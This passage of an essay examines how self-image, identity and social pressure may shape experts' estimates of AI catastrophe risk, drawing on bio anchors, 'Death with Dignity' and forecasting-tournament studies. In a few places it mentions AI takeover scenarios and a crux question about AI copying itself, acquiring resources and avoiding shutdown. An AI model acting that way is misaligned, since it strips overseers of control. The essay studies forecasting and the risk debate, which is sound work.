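These events also changed which estimates sound sober. In 2016, an AI researcher who gave a 10% chance of extinction risked sounding like a crank, but in 2026 an employee of an AI company can give the same estimate and many colleagues will agree. If experts shade their estimates to sound sober, we would expect them to shade towards whatever their audience considers moderate. At an AI company, that could lead someone who believes the chance is 60% to give a lower number, and someone who believes it is 0.1% to give a higher one.

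### Two meanings of "conservative"

Even when two people agree on the probability, they may disagree about how a sober person should respond to it. In early 1939, soon after the discovery of nuclear fission, the physicist Leo Szilard worried that uranium could sustain a chain reaction and make a bomb possible. Enrico Fermi called this a remote possibility. When Isidor Rabi asked what "remote" meant, Fermi said ten per cent, and Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if people may die of it. Fermi achieved a chain reaction less than four years later, and Yudkowsky counts his estimate among history's failed forecasts, describing it as 90% confidence that a chain reaction was impossible.

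Szilard later recalled that he and Fermi had both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, and Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. They could have disagreed this way even if both had put the chance at 10%. At that probability, a precaution that fully prevents the harm is worth taking whenever the harm is more than ten times as bad as the precaution.

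Szilard wanted secrecy as a precaution. In 1940 he pressed Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that graphite could help sustain a chain reaction, and Fermi reluctantly agreed. German physicists measured graphite wrongly and gave up on it, and seeing the American result might have corrected them. People rarely retell stories about precautions against dangers that never arrived, so this story doesn't show that Szilard's kind of conservatism is always better.

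Seeing oneself as sober can push an estimate either way. Someone whose evidence supports a 10% risk might say 3% to avoid causing a panic, or 30% to be on the safe side. In both cases, a view about how people should respond has changed the person's estimate of what will happen.

### Respectability among concerned experts

Critics also accuse some people who aren't sceptics of trying to sound sober. In December 2025, Yudkowsky (2025) accused Open Philanthropy, a large funder that had just renamed itself Coefficient Giving, of doing this.

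Yudkowsky claimed that before ChatGPT, Open Philanthropy's funding followed two beliefs, that AGI was probably at least 30 years away and that the chance of ruin was below 10%. He cited a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher there, as an example of the first and Carlsmith's 5% estimate as an example of the second. He compared the funder to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship who, just as others start to notice the lifeboats, announces a 10% chance that it will sink as early as next week. He called the staff earnest people who had underestimated how hard it is to keep their beliefs from being influenced by "what plays well with our funders and friends", and he did not accuse anyone of lying.

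Cotra's report is a good place to look for such an influence, because she explained her choices. Her model, known as "bio anchors", estimates how much computation it would take to train an AI that transforms the world, and when someone will be able to afford it. She estimated the amount by averaging several guesses based on biology, such as the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime, or that all animal brains performed over evolution. She estimated the date by projecting spending, chip prices, and progress in algorithms, which lets developers achieve the same result with less computation. Her median was around 2050.

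The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, thinks most of this has held up well and that one number caused most of the error. Cotra assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but later measurements put the figure at about 200%. Because of this and some smaller errors, the model predicted that developers' effective computation, which counts both better algorithms and more chips, would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. When an analyst put the measured rates into a later version of the model, the estimated date for AGI moved to 2030.

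Cotra wrote that she had done very little research on how fast the computation needed for transformative AI would fall. The main study she used found that the computation needed for one image-recognition task had halved every 16 months. She suspected that progress towards transformative AI would be slower, since researchers can't optimise for it directly, and chose halving times of two to three and a half years. She added that some readers might reasonably assume faster progress than the study found.

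A simplified calculation shows roughly how much her adjustment mattered. Suppose AGI needs a trillion times the effective computation of the best model in 2020, growth never slows, and everything except algorithms follows Cotra's assumptions. If algorithms improve at her 30% a year, the wait is about 22 years. It is 18 years at the study's 68%, and 13 at the measured 200%. Her adjustment therefore accounts for about four of the nine extra years, and the other five come from relying on an unrepresentative study. A wish to sound respectable could have influenced the adjustment, but it is a poor explanation for her reliance on that study, because she knew of only one other systematic study and thought it less relevant.

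Others think the whole method was at fault. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that Cotra had no reliable way to choose the biological comparisons, and notes that nematode worms perform over 90% of the computation in the evolutionary comparison. If so, a motive could have influenced many more of her choices. One comment under that essay argues that any bureaucracy can get somebody to write a 169-page report that sincerely reaches a conclusion the bureaucracy doesn't find shocking.

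Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for short timelines, changed the numbers in Cotra's spreadsheet to ones he thought more accurate and got a median of about 2030. In the LessWrong thread, Yudkowsky took this as a sign that people start with an intuition and then look for numbers to match. Kokotajlo replied that he thought working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he found it hard to be sure. Nobody can tell from the finished spreadsheets who is right, because his intuitions and his numbers would end up agreeing either way.

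### What the people concerned answered

Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, partly conceded the point about timelines. In 2021 he had put the chance of transformative AI at 50% by 2060 and at least 10% by 2036, and he now puts it above 50% by about 2031. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), he called Cotra's model the biggest input into his timelines apart from trust in other people. But he wrote in the LessWrong thread that he had considered even a 10% chance by 2036 a good reason for urgent action, and that he had spent a lot of time on what to do if only three, five or ten years remained. Another commenter thought that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone towards scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky described, because staff thought they could do more good in those.

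This is Szilard's kind of conservatism. It answers criticism of a funder's spending better than criticism of its estimates, because a funder can prepare for advanced AI to arrive early and still call that less likely than the evidence suggests.

Other answers concern pressure to conform. A researcher whose centre received money from Open Philanthropy agreed with Yudkowsky about the funder's typical beliefs around 2020. But when this researcher once asked someone at the funder for an opinion, the person declined to give one so that grantees wouldn't simply adopt it. That is good evidence that the funder recognised the problem, though grantees could still guess its views from its reports.

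Yudkowsky had also blamed effective altruists in Oxford. The philosopher Toby Ord replied on the Effective Altruism Forum with results from a 2017 exercise, in which eight people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each drew a curve of when they expected AGI, without seeing the others'. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three times), 2035, 2054 and 2079, so the middle answer was 2034. This is strong evidence against the claim about Oxford, at least for timelines. It may also suggest that concerned experts expected AI sooner in private than Cotra's report did in public, but the two forecasts came from different people, and Cotra's was for "transformative AI" rather than AGI.

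Experts can have reasons besides respectability for keeping short timelines private. One commenter in the LessWrong thread recalled a confidential talk in 2018 by two people close to the funder. The speakers took short timelines seriously but wouldn't say so publicly, because they feared that others would hear that AI was important and miss that it was dangerous. Outsiders would have heard only the calmer opinions, just as if the speakers had been afraid of embarrassment.

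The clearest evidence that reputation mattered is a grant decision described by another commenter. According to the commenter, Open Philanthropy wrote that it could have given Yudkowsky's institute anything from $0.5 million to $1.5 million, and that it chose the lower figure because of the signal a larger grant would send. If this is right, concern about appearances influenced how the funder treated people with very high estimates, but it doesn't show that this concern influenced the funder's own estimates.

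It also matters whom Cotra would have been trying to impress. Her 2020 report projected training runs costing $1 billion by 2025. Two years later, superforecasters expected the largest run of 2024 to cost only $35 million. Her forecast was bold compared with theirs or with those of most academics, and a wish to look respectable to outsiders should have made it more cautious. All her main errors made AGI seem further away, as such a bias would, but nearly everyone else made the same mistake. She may still have wanted to look respectable to her own circle, and her estimates before and after colleagues commented on drafts would be better evidence of that than the report itself.

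Some people also deny that Cotra's date was wrong. Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), pointed out that she had defined transformative AI as software that could make the world economy grow about ten times faster, and he still thought 2045 was a reasonable median for that. Another participant noted that Yudkowsky had bet at even odds in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by 2030, and that his forecast could turn out worse than Cotra's if AI that powerful arrives after 2037. Yudkowsky answered that he had actually believed that nobody knew.

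### Optimism as a conclusion and as a trait

People who call themselves optimists about AI can mean either that the evidence points to a good outcome or that hope is part of who they are. Those who mean the first should become less optimistic if the evidence gets worse, but to those who mean the second, losing optimism feels like a failure of character.

Belrose and Pope's November 2023 essay "AI is easy to control" mostly argues for optimism as a conclusion. They put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at roughly 1%. They argue that developers can inspect and change every number inside an AI, which nobody can do to a human brain, that developers can test it in as many artificial situations as they like, and that training directly changes whatever produced a bad answer. Researchers can check these claims. If access to the numbers turned out to help very little because nobody could work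 out what they meant, the estimate should rise.

But Belrose and Pope also called themselves "AI optimists". They could raise their estimate from 1% to 3% without anyone noticing, but raising it to 30% would make the name awkward and might disappoint their readers. That gives them a motive to resist large changes, though it isn't evidence that they have done so.

Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published a month earlier, is much more about what sort of person to be. Many of its lines begin with "We believe". It praises ambition and courage, lists "patron saints", and names existential risk among its enemies. It also says that slowing AI down will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and calls those deaths "a form of murder". Readers who accept this have a moral reason to keep their estimate of the danger low, because a high estimate would support slowing down.

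The manifesto gives no probability of catastrophe. In an earlier essay, "Why AI Will Save the World", Andreessen argued that an AI wouldn't decide to kill people because it is not alive and doesn't want anything. A reader could find a flaw in that argument and still admire everything in the manifesto. Andreessen also invests in AI companies, so if something did bias his view, it would be hard to tell whether it was his financial interest or his self-image.

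A person can be an optimist without thinking the risk from AI is low. Someone who expects an 80% chance of a wonderful future and a 20% chance of catastrophe could call themselves hopeful. Amodei, who has given catastrophe similar odds, has written at length about how good the future could be. Optimism biases a person's estimate of the risk only if they think optimists aren't supposed to worry.

Other optimists accept that AI may replace humanity and welcome it. "The Memetics of AI Successionism", a 2025 essay by the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit, describes how this view could spread. People who build AI want to think of themselves as good, as Bengio did, and many others are used to thinking of technological progress as good. The possibility that AI will replace people conflicts with both beliefs, which is painful. Kulveit expects people to be drawn to ideas that remove the pain by presenting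 the replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable, for instance by describing AIs as humanity's children or the next stage of evolution.

Kulveit mostly describes this mechanism and doesn't try to refute the ideas. A comforting idea can be true, and a philosopher could reach the same view by thinking carefully about which minds matter. His account would be more convincing if people who feel the conflict most, such as engineers at AI companies who expect AI to replace humanity, were more likely to welcome that outcome than philosophers who also expect it but don't help build AI. Nobody seems to have made this comparison.

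Welcoming AI successors can lower a person's p(doom) without changing their forecast of events. The last of Carlsmith's six steps is that humanity's permanent loss of power would be a catastrophe, and he gave it 95%. Someone who agrees with him about the first five steps but puts the last at 50% will estimate the risk at 2.7% instead of 5%. Because they both expect the same events, no evidence about how AI systems behave would make their estimates agree.

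## Seeing oneself as farsighted or willing to face doom

People who want to seem sober or hopeful mostly have reason to give low estimates of AI risk. People who take pride in seeing what others miss, or in being able to bear a grim truth, can have reason to give high ones. Herd mentioned these two self-images together, but they favour different beliefs.

People who see themselves as *farsighted* want to have been right before almost anyone else. This rewards early and unusual beliefs, which needn't be gloomy. Someone who bought shares in a chipmaker in 2015 because they expected AI to make everyone rich could be as proud of their foresight as someone who expected extinction. People who see themselves as *doom-aware* want to be able to face the worst. This rewards bleak beliefs and refusing comfort, regardless of who held the belief first.

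The two self-images have different effects when a gloomy opinion becomes popular. A 10% chance of extinction is as grim an estimate now as it was in 2016, but it has become too common to show much foresight. People who see themselves as farsighted therefore have a reason to look for a new unusual opinion, while people who see themselves as willing to face doom can keep the old one.

In a group where nearly everyone worries about AI, the unusual opinion may be that the danger is small. One effective altruist listed the influences on their view of AI risk and marked those that shouldn't count. They admitted that agreeing AI was the world's most important problem felt boring, and that arguing for something contrarian was more fun. So a wish to be farsighted can lower someone's estimate of the risk as well as raise it.

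### Why a gloomy belief can be convenient

Concerned researchers often say they would love to be wrong. Violet Hour, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that this could mean two things. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 80%, and someone invents a much better way to control AI. The researcher can lower the estimate to 40% and still think that 80% was reasonable at the time. If someone instead finds a mistake that has been in the researcher's main argument for ten years, the estimate falls just as far, but the researcher also learns that they have been reasoning badly. Violet Hour thinks the second kind of news is much harder to accept, especially for people who identify with their ability to think carefully.

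A gloomy belief can be convenient because giving it up would threaten other things the researcher likes to believe. If the danger was always small, the researcher's projects mattered less than they thought, and perhaps the community they were proud to join did too. A researcher who has warned the public would also have to retract the warning. Another commenter, who had studied cognitive biases for years, said that people concerned about AI risk have emotional reasons to believe in doom, including the desire to be proved right after taking a position.

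Violet Hour claimed only that pessimists won't always welcome an argument for hope, not that they reason worse than other people, and noted that there are plenty of incentives to be more optimistic. Researchers could test this claim by showing concerned experts evidence that AI systems are easy to correct. They could tell half the experts that this is a recent improvement, and the other half that it was always true but earlier tests had missed it. Both groups would learn the same thing about today's systems, but if Violet Hour is right, the first group should accept it more readily.

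In one forum discussion, a superforecaster wrote that the belief that AI risk is high seems "fairly central to rationalist identity". The superforecaster argued that rationalists are a small group with a strong sense of superiority to outsiders, and that such groups rarely judge their central beliefs dispassionately. But the superforecaster conceded that rationalists might be an exception because they value changing their minds so highly, and that they knew more about AI risk than superforecasters did. The superforecaster's own estimate of the risk had moved towards theirs, though it was still far below 50%. Someone replied that people who feel good about changing their minds will do it more often, and usually in the direction of the truth.

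"Central" could just mean that most rationalists think the risk is high, which wouldn't give anyone a motive to keep believing it. They would have a motive if changing their minds made them feel less like rationalists. But rationalists also admire people who admit mistakes, so someone who publicly lowered their estimate might feel more like one. That admiration is probably easiest to earn by admitting a small mistake. Someone who admits to misjudging the subject they have focused on for ten years shows open-mindedness, but also gives others a reason to doubt their judgement.

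### One belief, two experiences

In a published conversation about the psychology of AI risk, Joep Meindertsma and Igor Ivanov are unusually frank about their own motives. Meindertsma founded PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, and Ivanov is a psychotherapist whose clients include people working on AI safety. Both call themselves doomers, and they warn readers that they notice the other camp's self-deceptions more easily than their own.

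Ivanov attributes part of his interest in AI safety to tribalism. He enjoys being in a group of very smart people who work on what may be the world's most important problem, and says "My ego likes this." He also finds the work fun. By contrast, more people than ever consider Meindertsma a lunatic, and he would much rather be writing databases. He had thought about AI safety for years without feeling afraid. After GPT-4 came out, he pictured how things could go wrong in his own life, and then cried every few days for about two months.

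The same belief flattered one man and hurt the other, and Ivanov felt pulled both ways. He thought superhuman AI might kill everyone in as little as two years, but was tempted to tell people ten so they wouldn't think he was crazy. He also suspects that people who expect to die soon become more depressed, and that depressed people find it easier to believe that everyone will die. He bases this on his own clients, whom he calls a small and biased sample. If he is right, low mood may make some people's estimates of the risk too high, even if they take no pride in facing doom.

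The conversation also shows how pride in refusing comfort could affect someone's reasoning. Meindertsma thinks many arguments for staying calm are ways of coping with a frightening idea, and he suggests that disagreement among sceptics is a sign of this. Some say that dangerous AI is far off, some that it will be safe by default, and some that it would be good for AI to replace people. But a sceptic needs to doubt only one of the six steps in Carlsmith's argument, so sceptics who had all thought carefully could still doubt different steps.

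People who suspect that they want to be reassured should discount reassuring arguments somewhat, but they go wrong if they dismiss an argument just because it is comforting. Suppose someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% hears three independent arguments against it, each with a Bayes factor of 3. Taken at face value, the arguments lower the estimate to about 4%. A cautious person who discounts each to a factor of 2 ends up at 11%. Someone who dismisses all three as wishful thinking stays at 50%, and may feel that they have resisted temptation each time.

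### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published a post announcing a new strategy called "Death with Dignity" for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. A colleague later explained, with approval from Yudkowsky and Soares, that the title was a joke, as was a passage near the end that presents the post as an April Fool's joke, but that the rest was serious. Yudkowsky thought humanity had almost no chance of surviving advanced AI, and suggested that people who agreed should aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

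He measures dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so each doubling of the odds earns the same amount of dignity. Going from one chance in 100,000 to two earns about as much as going from 20% to 33%. Whatever raises the chance of survival most also earns the most dignity, so this measure doesn't change which project someone should choose, but it gives people who expect to fail either way a goal they can reach.

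Much of the post warns against things people might do in despair, such as panicking in public, lying to keep others calm or breaking ordinary ethical rules. Yudkowsky also tells people not to assume a clever plan will work just because humanity is doomed otherwise. He says people who do this once go on to do it again. Someone who makes four independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, is planning for a world that has only about a 1 in 600 chance of being the real one.

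Readers can easily find a doom-aware identity in Yudkowsky's post. He turns "dignity", already a word of praise, into a measure, and promises that anyone who earns humanity one point of it personally earns a hundred. He contrasts people who go on living in reality with those who listen to more comforting voices, and says that by "pessimist" he means a realist. Readers who want to belong with the realists have a reason to agree that humanity's odds of survival are terrible. MIRI had published long discussions of its reasons in the preceding months, but the post mostly takes those odds for granted, so readers can adopt its attitude without examining the case for them.

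On another reading, the post praises honesty, and Yudkowsky is gloomy only because he thinks honesty leads there. He tells an imaginary questioner, who asks how to choose which mental world to live in, to work out what is true and let nothing else count. Someone who followed this advice would become more hopeful as soon as the evidence improved. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* presents dying with dignity as a way to keep going, because people who see no decent chance of success often do nothing. They might give up research and lie in bed depressed, or spend a high salary on short-term pleasures.

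MIRI's staff rejected the first reading. The same colleague wrote that it was obviously false that MIRI was making pessimism part of its identity and would refuse to become more optimistic. People usually don't notice their own motives, so this denial is weak evidence, and their estimates are better evidence. In 2014 Soares reportedly gave only a 5% chance that people would program sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. He later raised his estimate of humanity's chances above 10%, after a conference in Puerto Rico where some important people impressed him by how cooperative and well informed they seemed. He lowered it again when politics got worse and he decided those people were less capable than he had thought. Five MIRI researchers who answered a survey about a year before the post put the chance of failure at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. The odds of failure in the highest answer are about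 25 times those in the lowest, so nobody seems to have needed near-certainty to work there. But only five people answered, and even 66% is high enough to satisfy someone who wants to feel they are facing doom.

The second reading is closer to what Yudkowsky recommends, but the first describes a real danger for his readers. It is much easier to tell whether a belief is grim than whether it is true, so someone who wants to feel dignified could accept a grim belief without checking that it is true.

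Many readers did not want to see themselves as dying with dignity. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts Yudkowsky's strategy but calls the phrase demotivating, because it makes people think of terminally ill patients who have stopped fighting. The essay suggests thinking like a card player who knows they are losing badly and plans for the few draws that could still win the game. It also mentions a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from hearing Yudkowsky say that every plan would fail. Commenters objected that a card player can count the winning draws, but nobody knows what could still save humanity. Someone who thinks like the card player can give the same odds of doom as someone who wants to die with dignity, so the appeal of dignity is a poor explanation for high estimates from people who dislike the idea.

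### Reasons to doubt the identity account

The commenter who had studied biases wrote that most "doomers" are enthusiastic about AI and think that, if it goes well, it could soon save them and the people they love from disease and death. The commenter felt strongly tempted to overrate arguments that AI is safe, because if those arguments were right, people could go ahead and build it. *Varieties of doom* similarly describes LessWrong as a community driven by the quest to defeat death. People who hope that AI will cure ageing have a strong motive to believe that it is safe, because they could die if it is delayed.

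This is a good objection to the idea that concerned people simply enjoy gloom, but a weaker one to Violet Hour's argument, because someone can long for a breakthrough and still hate to discover that they never needed one. The two motives oppose each other, and it isn't obvious which is stronger.

The belief can also be very painful, and people usually avoid painful beliefs. *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine* (Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues) reports five studies of how people respond to predictions of humanity's end. In the first two, people who firmly believed in an immortal soul were less resistant to an article predicting the end than people without that belief, presumably because they had less to lose. People who expect death to be final should therefore find extinction especially hard to accept, which gives them a motive to underestimate the risk. In the last three studies,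 however, thinking about symbolic immortality, such as living on through one's work or descendants, made believers in a soul more resistant to scientific evidence that humanity would end.

People can still be proud of holding a belief that causes them pain. People run marathons partly because running them hurts, and someone who has wept over AI risk may be proud of having faced it. But it seems unlikely that many people would endure months of misery for this pride alone, when they could get some of it by worrying about a smaller danger.

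The identity may also come after the belief. Someone who concludes from the evidence that catastrophe is likely may cope by thinking of themselves as brave. Meindertsma's history fits this order, since he took the arguments seriously for years before he felt afraid or founded a campaign. An identity that formed this way could still keep someone's estimate high if later evidence pointed to a lower risk.

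### What the public believes about the end of the world

In *End of world beliefs are common, diverse…*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) studied apocalyptic beliefs in the general public. They ran six pilot studies with 2,079 people, then a main study of 1,409 American adults using an analysis planned in advance. The main sample included Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people. About a third thought the world would end within their lifetime.

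The researchers asked people how soon they expected the end, whether humans would cause it, whether a divine or supernatural force would, how much personal control they felt they had over it, and whether it would be good or bad. They then randomly assigned each person to answer questions about one kind of global risk (economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological). People rated how severe the risk was and how much of it they would tolerate, and said whether they would support extreme measures against it. According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), these measures included martial law and spending 10% of America's GDP.

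People who thought the end was near, or that humans would cause it, rated the risks as more severe. Those who expected a divine cause were less willing to support extreme measures against the risks. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans and predict responses to existential hazards*, reports that these patterns remained after the researchers accounted for traits such as neuroticism and conservatism. People who thought the end would be good were more willing to support extreme measures, which puzzled the researchers. According to StudyFinds, end-of-world beliefs accounted for roughly 15% of the variation in perceived severity, a moderate link equivalent to a correlation of about 0.39.

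A person's general picture of how the world will end is correlated with their judgement of particular dangers, but this is weak evidence about why AI experts disagree. The researchers measured beliefs about the end of the world, not pride in facing it, and they didn't randomly assign those beliefs. Someone who already thinks that AI or nuclear war will soon kill everyone will report both that the end is near and that the risk is severe, so part of the correlation may come from measuring the same opinion twice. Only about 280 people would have answered questions about technological risks, which included disinformation as well as AI.

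The participants also had different events in mind. Billet told DW (*American apocalypse*, 2026) that some people use "the end of the world" to mean human extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a transformation that leads to utopia. He thinks expecting a utopia, and a personal role in bringing it about, can help people cope with frightening threats. An AI researcher who expects extinction does not have this way of coping.

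Members of the public may not take their own predictions of doom very seriously. Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) cites a May 2012 poll in which one in seven people around the world said the end was near, but few of them seem to have taken out large loans they never expected to repay. The essay suggests that some people may enjoy such predictions more than they fear them, but it says that climate scientists who predict catastrophe behave very differently. Many concerned AI researchers have likewise changed careers because of what they expect. This suggests that they mean what they say, though it also gives them more to lose by changing their minds.

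### A researcher who changes an estimate and loses no friends

Suppose a researcher lowers their estimate of AI risk from 80% to 20%. They still think advanced AI will tend to seek power, but now expect people to catch it in time. They knew their friends wouldn't mind the change, and a 20% risk is still large enough to justify their job. Neither their community nor their theory gave them much reason to resist the change, so if they did resist it, their self-image is a likely cause.

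If only evidence matters, the researcher's estimate should fall from 80% to 20% once they have evidence against catastrophe with a combined Bayes factor of 16, which takes the odds from 4 to 1 down to 1 to 4. An attached researcher might give each piece of evidence only half its proper weight, measured in logarithms, so the same evidence would have a combined factor of 4 and leave them at 50%. But Little's proof implies that an observer couldn't tell them apart from an unattached colleague who found the evidence less convincing. The researcher did eventually reach 20%, so any attachment can only have delayed them, as it may have delayed Bengio.

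The identity account makes other predictions that the evidence account doesn't. Suppose an experimenter gives a group of concerned researchers the same reassuring paper, but first reminds some of them that they warned about AI long before most people did and that many experts now agree with them. The reminder contains no new information about AI, so it shouldn't change how they judge the paper if the evidence account is right. If they want to feel farsighted, the reminder should make them more willing to accept the paper, because they can lower their estimates of the risk and still take credit for the early warning.

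The reminder should help doom-aware researchers much less, because they would be losing a grim belief rather than credit for having been early. They might replace that belief with another grim one. Some replacements would be reasonable. A researcher who becomes less worried about losing control of AI may have good reason to worry more about tyranny, since AI that obeys people could also obey a dictator. But if the researcher's estimates of the danger from asteroids and volcanoes also rose, the evidence about AI couldn't explain the increase.

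## What studies of disagreeing experts found

Nobody seems to have tried such reminders on AI researchers. But researchers have had experts who disagree about AI risk debate each other at length, surveyed them about what they know, and scored their forecasts. Most of these studies weren't designed to detect attachments, so they mainly help test other explanations of the disagreement.

### Two attempts at persuasion

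Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity for 169 superforecasters and domain experts. It rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

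Experts also rated extinction from nuclear weapons and biological threats as more likely than superforecasters did. The culture of AI safety can't explain those differences, though the gap was much wider for AI.

Critics thought the tournament hadn't really tested persuasion. In July 2023, Scott Alexander wrote that he suspected many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI, and that some of the "AI experts" might be people who make robot arms. The institute had already run a smaller, more intensive study that April and May, an adversarial collaboration in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds.

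For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people for each side. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasons well. For the concerned side, the organisers wanted people likely to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. They started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, then searched more widely among safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. "Existential catastrophe" meant extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years that left either fewer than a million people or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

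Over eight weeks, participants argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with an opponent, and the two tried to summarise each other's views. The sceptics also read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky and questioned outside experts on AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate explained little of this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring. Another had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover, which isn't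 necessarily a more hopeful view. The sceptics' mean estimate, unlike their median, fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

The original report's subtitle mentions both the potential and the pitfalls of adversarial collaboration. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) later published the study in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, with a subtitle that mentions only the limits. Beliefs can also resist change in debates outside AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such collaborations reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated.

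### Four explanations for the gap

The organisers considered four explanations for the disagreement: that the two sides hadn't understood each other, that they expected different things to happen by 2030, that they expected different things in the longer run, and that they disagreed about matters well beyond AI.

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the disagreement well. When the organisers asked everyone at the end for the best arguments on each side, the two groups gave similar answers. For example, concerned participants knew that sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard, and sceptics knew that concerned participants thought alignment was an unsolved technical problem. Most people on each side were satisfied with the other group, although one sceptic complained that the concerned participants spent too much time in "silos that lack ideological diversity".

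But understanding an argument doesn't protect anyone from motivated reasoning. The students in Taber and Lodge's experiments understood the arguments they disliked well enough to spend extra time criticising them. An expert attached to one view could summarise the opposing case perfectly and still ask "Must I believe this?" at every step.

Expectations about the next few years also explained little of the disagreement. Organisers and participants proposed about 250 possible cruxes, and participants made forecasts on the most promising few dozen. Of these, the question that would bring the sides closest together was whether METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7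 percentage points to 21.5, on average.

This is partly arithmetic. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate above 1%, because otherwise their estimate should already be above 0.1%. So no question about the near future could have been expected to move the median sceptic much.

The sides were much closer about the distant future. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median estimates of 90% among sceptics and 88% among concerned participants. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives miserable within the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. But they disagreed about timing, with the median concerned participant expecting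 AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045 and the median sceptic by 2450.

These answers count against the idea that the sceptics couldn't accept a grim future. Several called their own estimates worryingly high, and one said "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". But a disaster several centuries away is easier to accept, because it doesn't threaten anyone's career, family or self-image as a level-headed person.

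The remaining explanation is a difference in worldview. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Concerned participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, whereas sceptics wanted real demonstrations of danger.

A worldview could be a reasonable summary of experience, something a person is attached to, or both. Superforecasters earned their reputations largely on questions with short deadlines (open for an average of 214 days in one large project), where it is often right to expect little change. That record is evidence that their method works on such questions, but it also gives them a reason to be proud of the method and to apply it where it may not work.

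Personality could matter too. The Forecasting Research Institute noticed that sceptics spent longer on each question and met deadlines more often, which may mean they were more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that concerned participants were more open to new experiences. A person would keep a personality trait, like a self-image, when moving between groups, so either could explain why an expert's estimate stays the same after a change of jobs and friends.

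Rosenberg and colleagues' evidence mainly weakens the idea that experts disagree because they haven't talked enough. The researchers don't claim to know how much of the disagreement comes from arguments, from worldviews that are hard to put into words, or from motives.

### Whether one's peers would change their minds

For each possible crux, participants gave the chance that it would happen and their estimate of AI risk if it did. The organisers then calculated what the estimate should be if it didn't. These are the median answers for four events that could happen by 2030:

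| Event | Chance it happens (concerned / sceptical) | Concerned estimate if it does / doesn't | Sceptical estimate if it does / doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers say their estimates of AI risk have halved | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster from the tournament gives at least a 5% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | 30% / 5% | 28% / 17% | 1.00% / 0.02% |
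| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1.00% / 0.10% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

The organisers ranked the questions by how much a participant should expect to learn from the answer, as a percentage of what they would learn from knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For concerned participants, this question was about alignment researchers and had a median score of 2.4%, while for sceptics it was about superforecasters and had a median of 1.2%. Both scores are low, but they were higher than those for questions about war between major powers, a theoretical solution to alignment and every measure of AI progress that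 the organisers tried for 2030.

Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely to reflect informational influence than normative influence, in which people follow their group. If people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds by 2030, something surprising has probably happened, and you would want to take it into account even before knowing what it was. They leave it to future research to separate the two kinds of influence.

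The wording of the question supports them. Participants seem to have imagined the whole world in which the event had happened, including its causes. If three of the five alignment researchers had halved their estimates, there would probably also have been a breakthrough in alignment, good news from tests or a strong new treaty. Their change of mind would then reflect several years of news, which no single test result could do.

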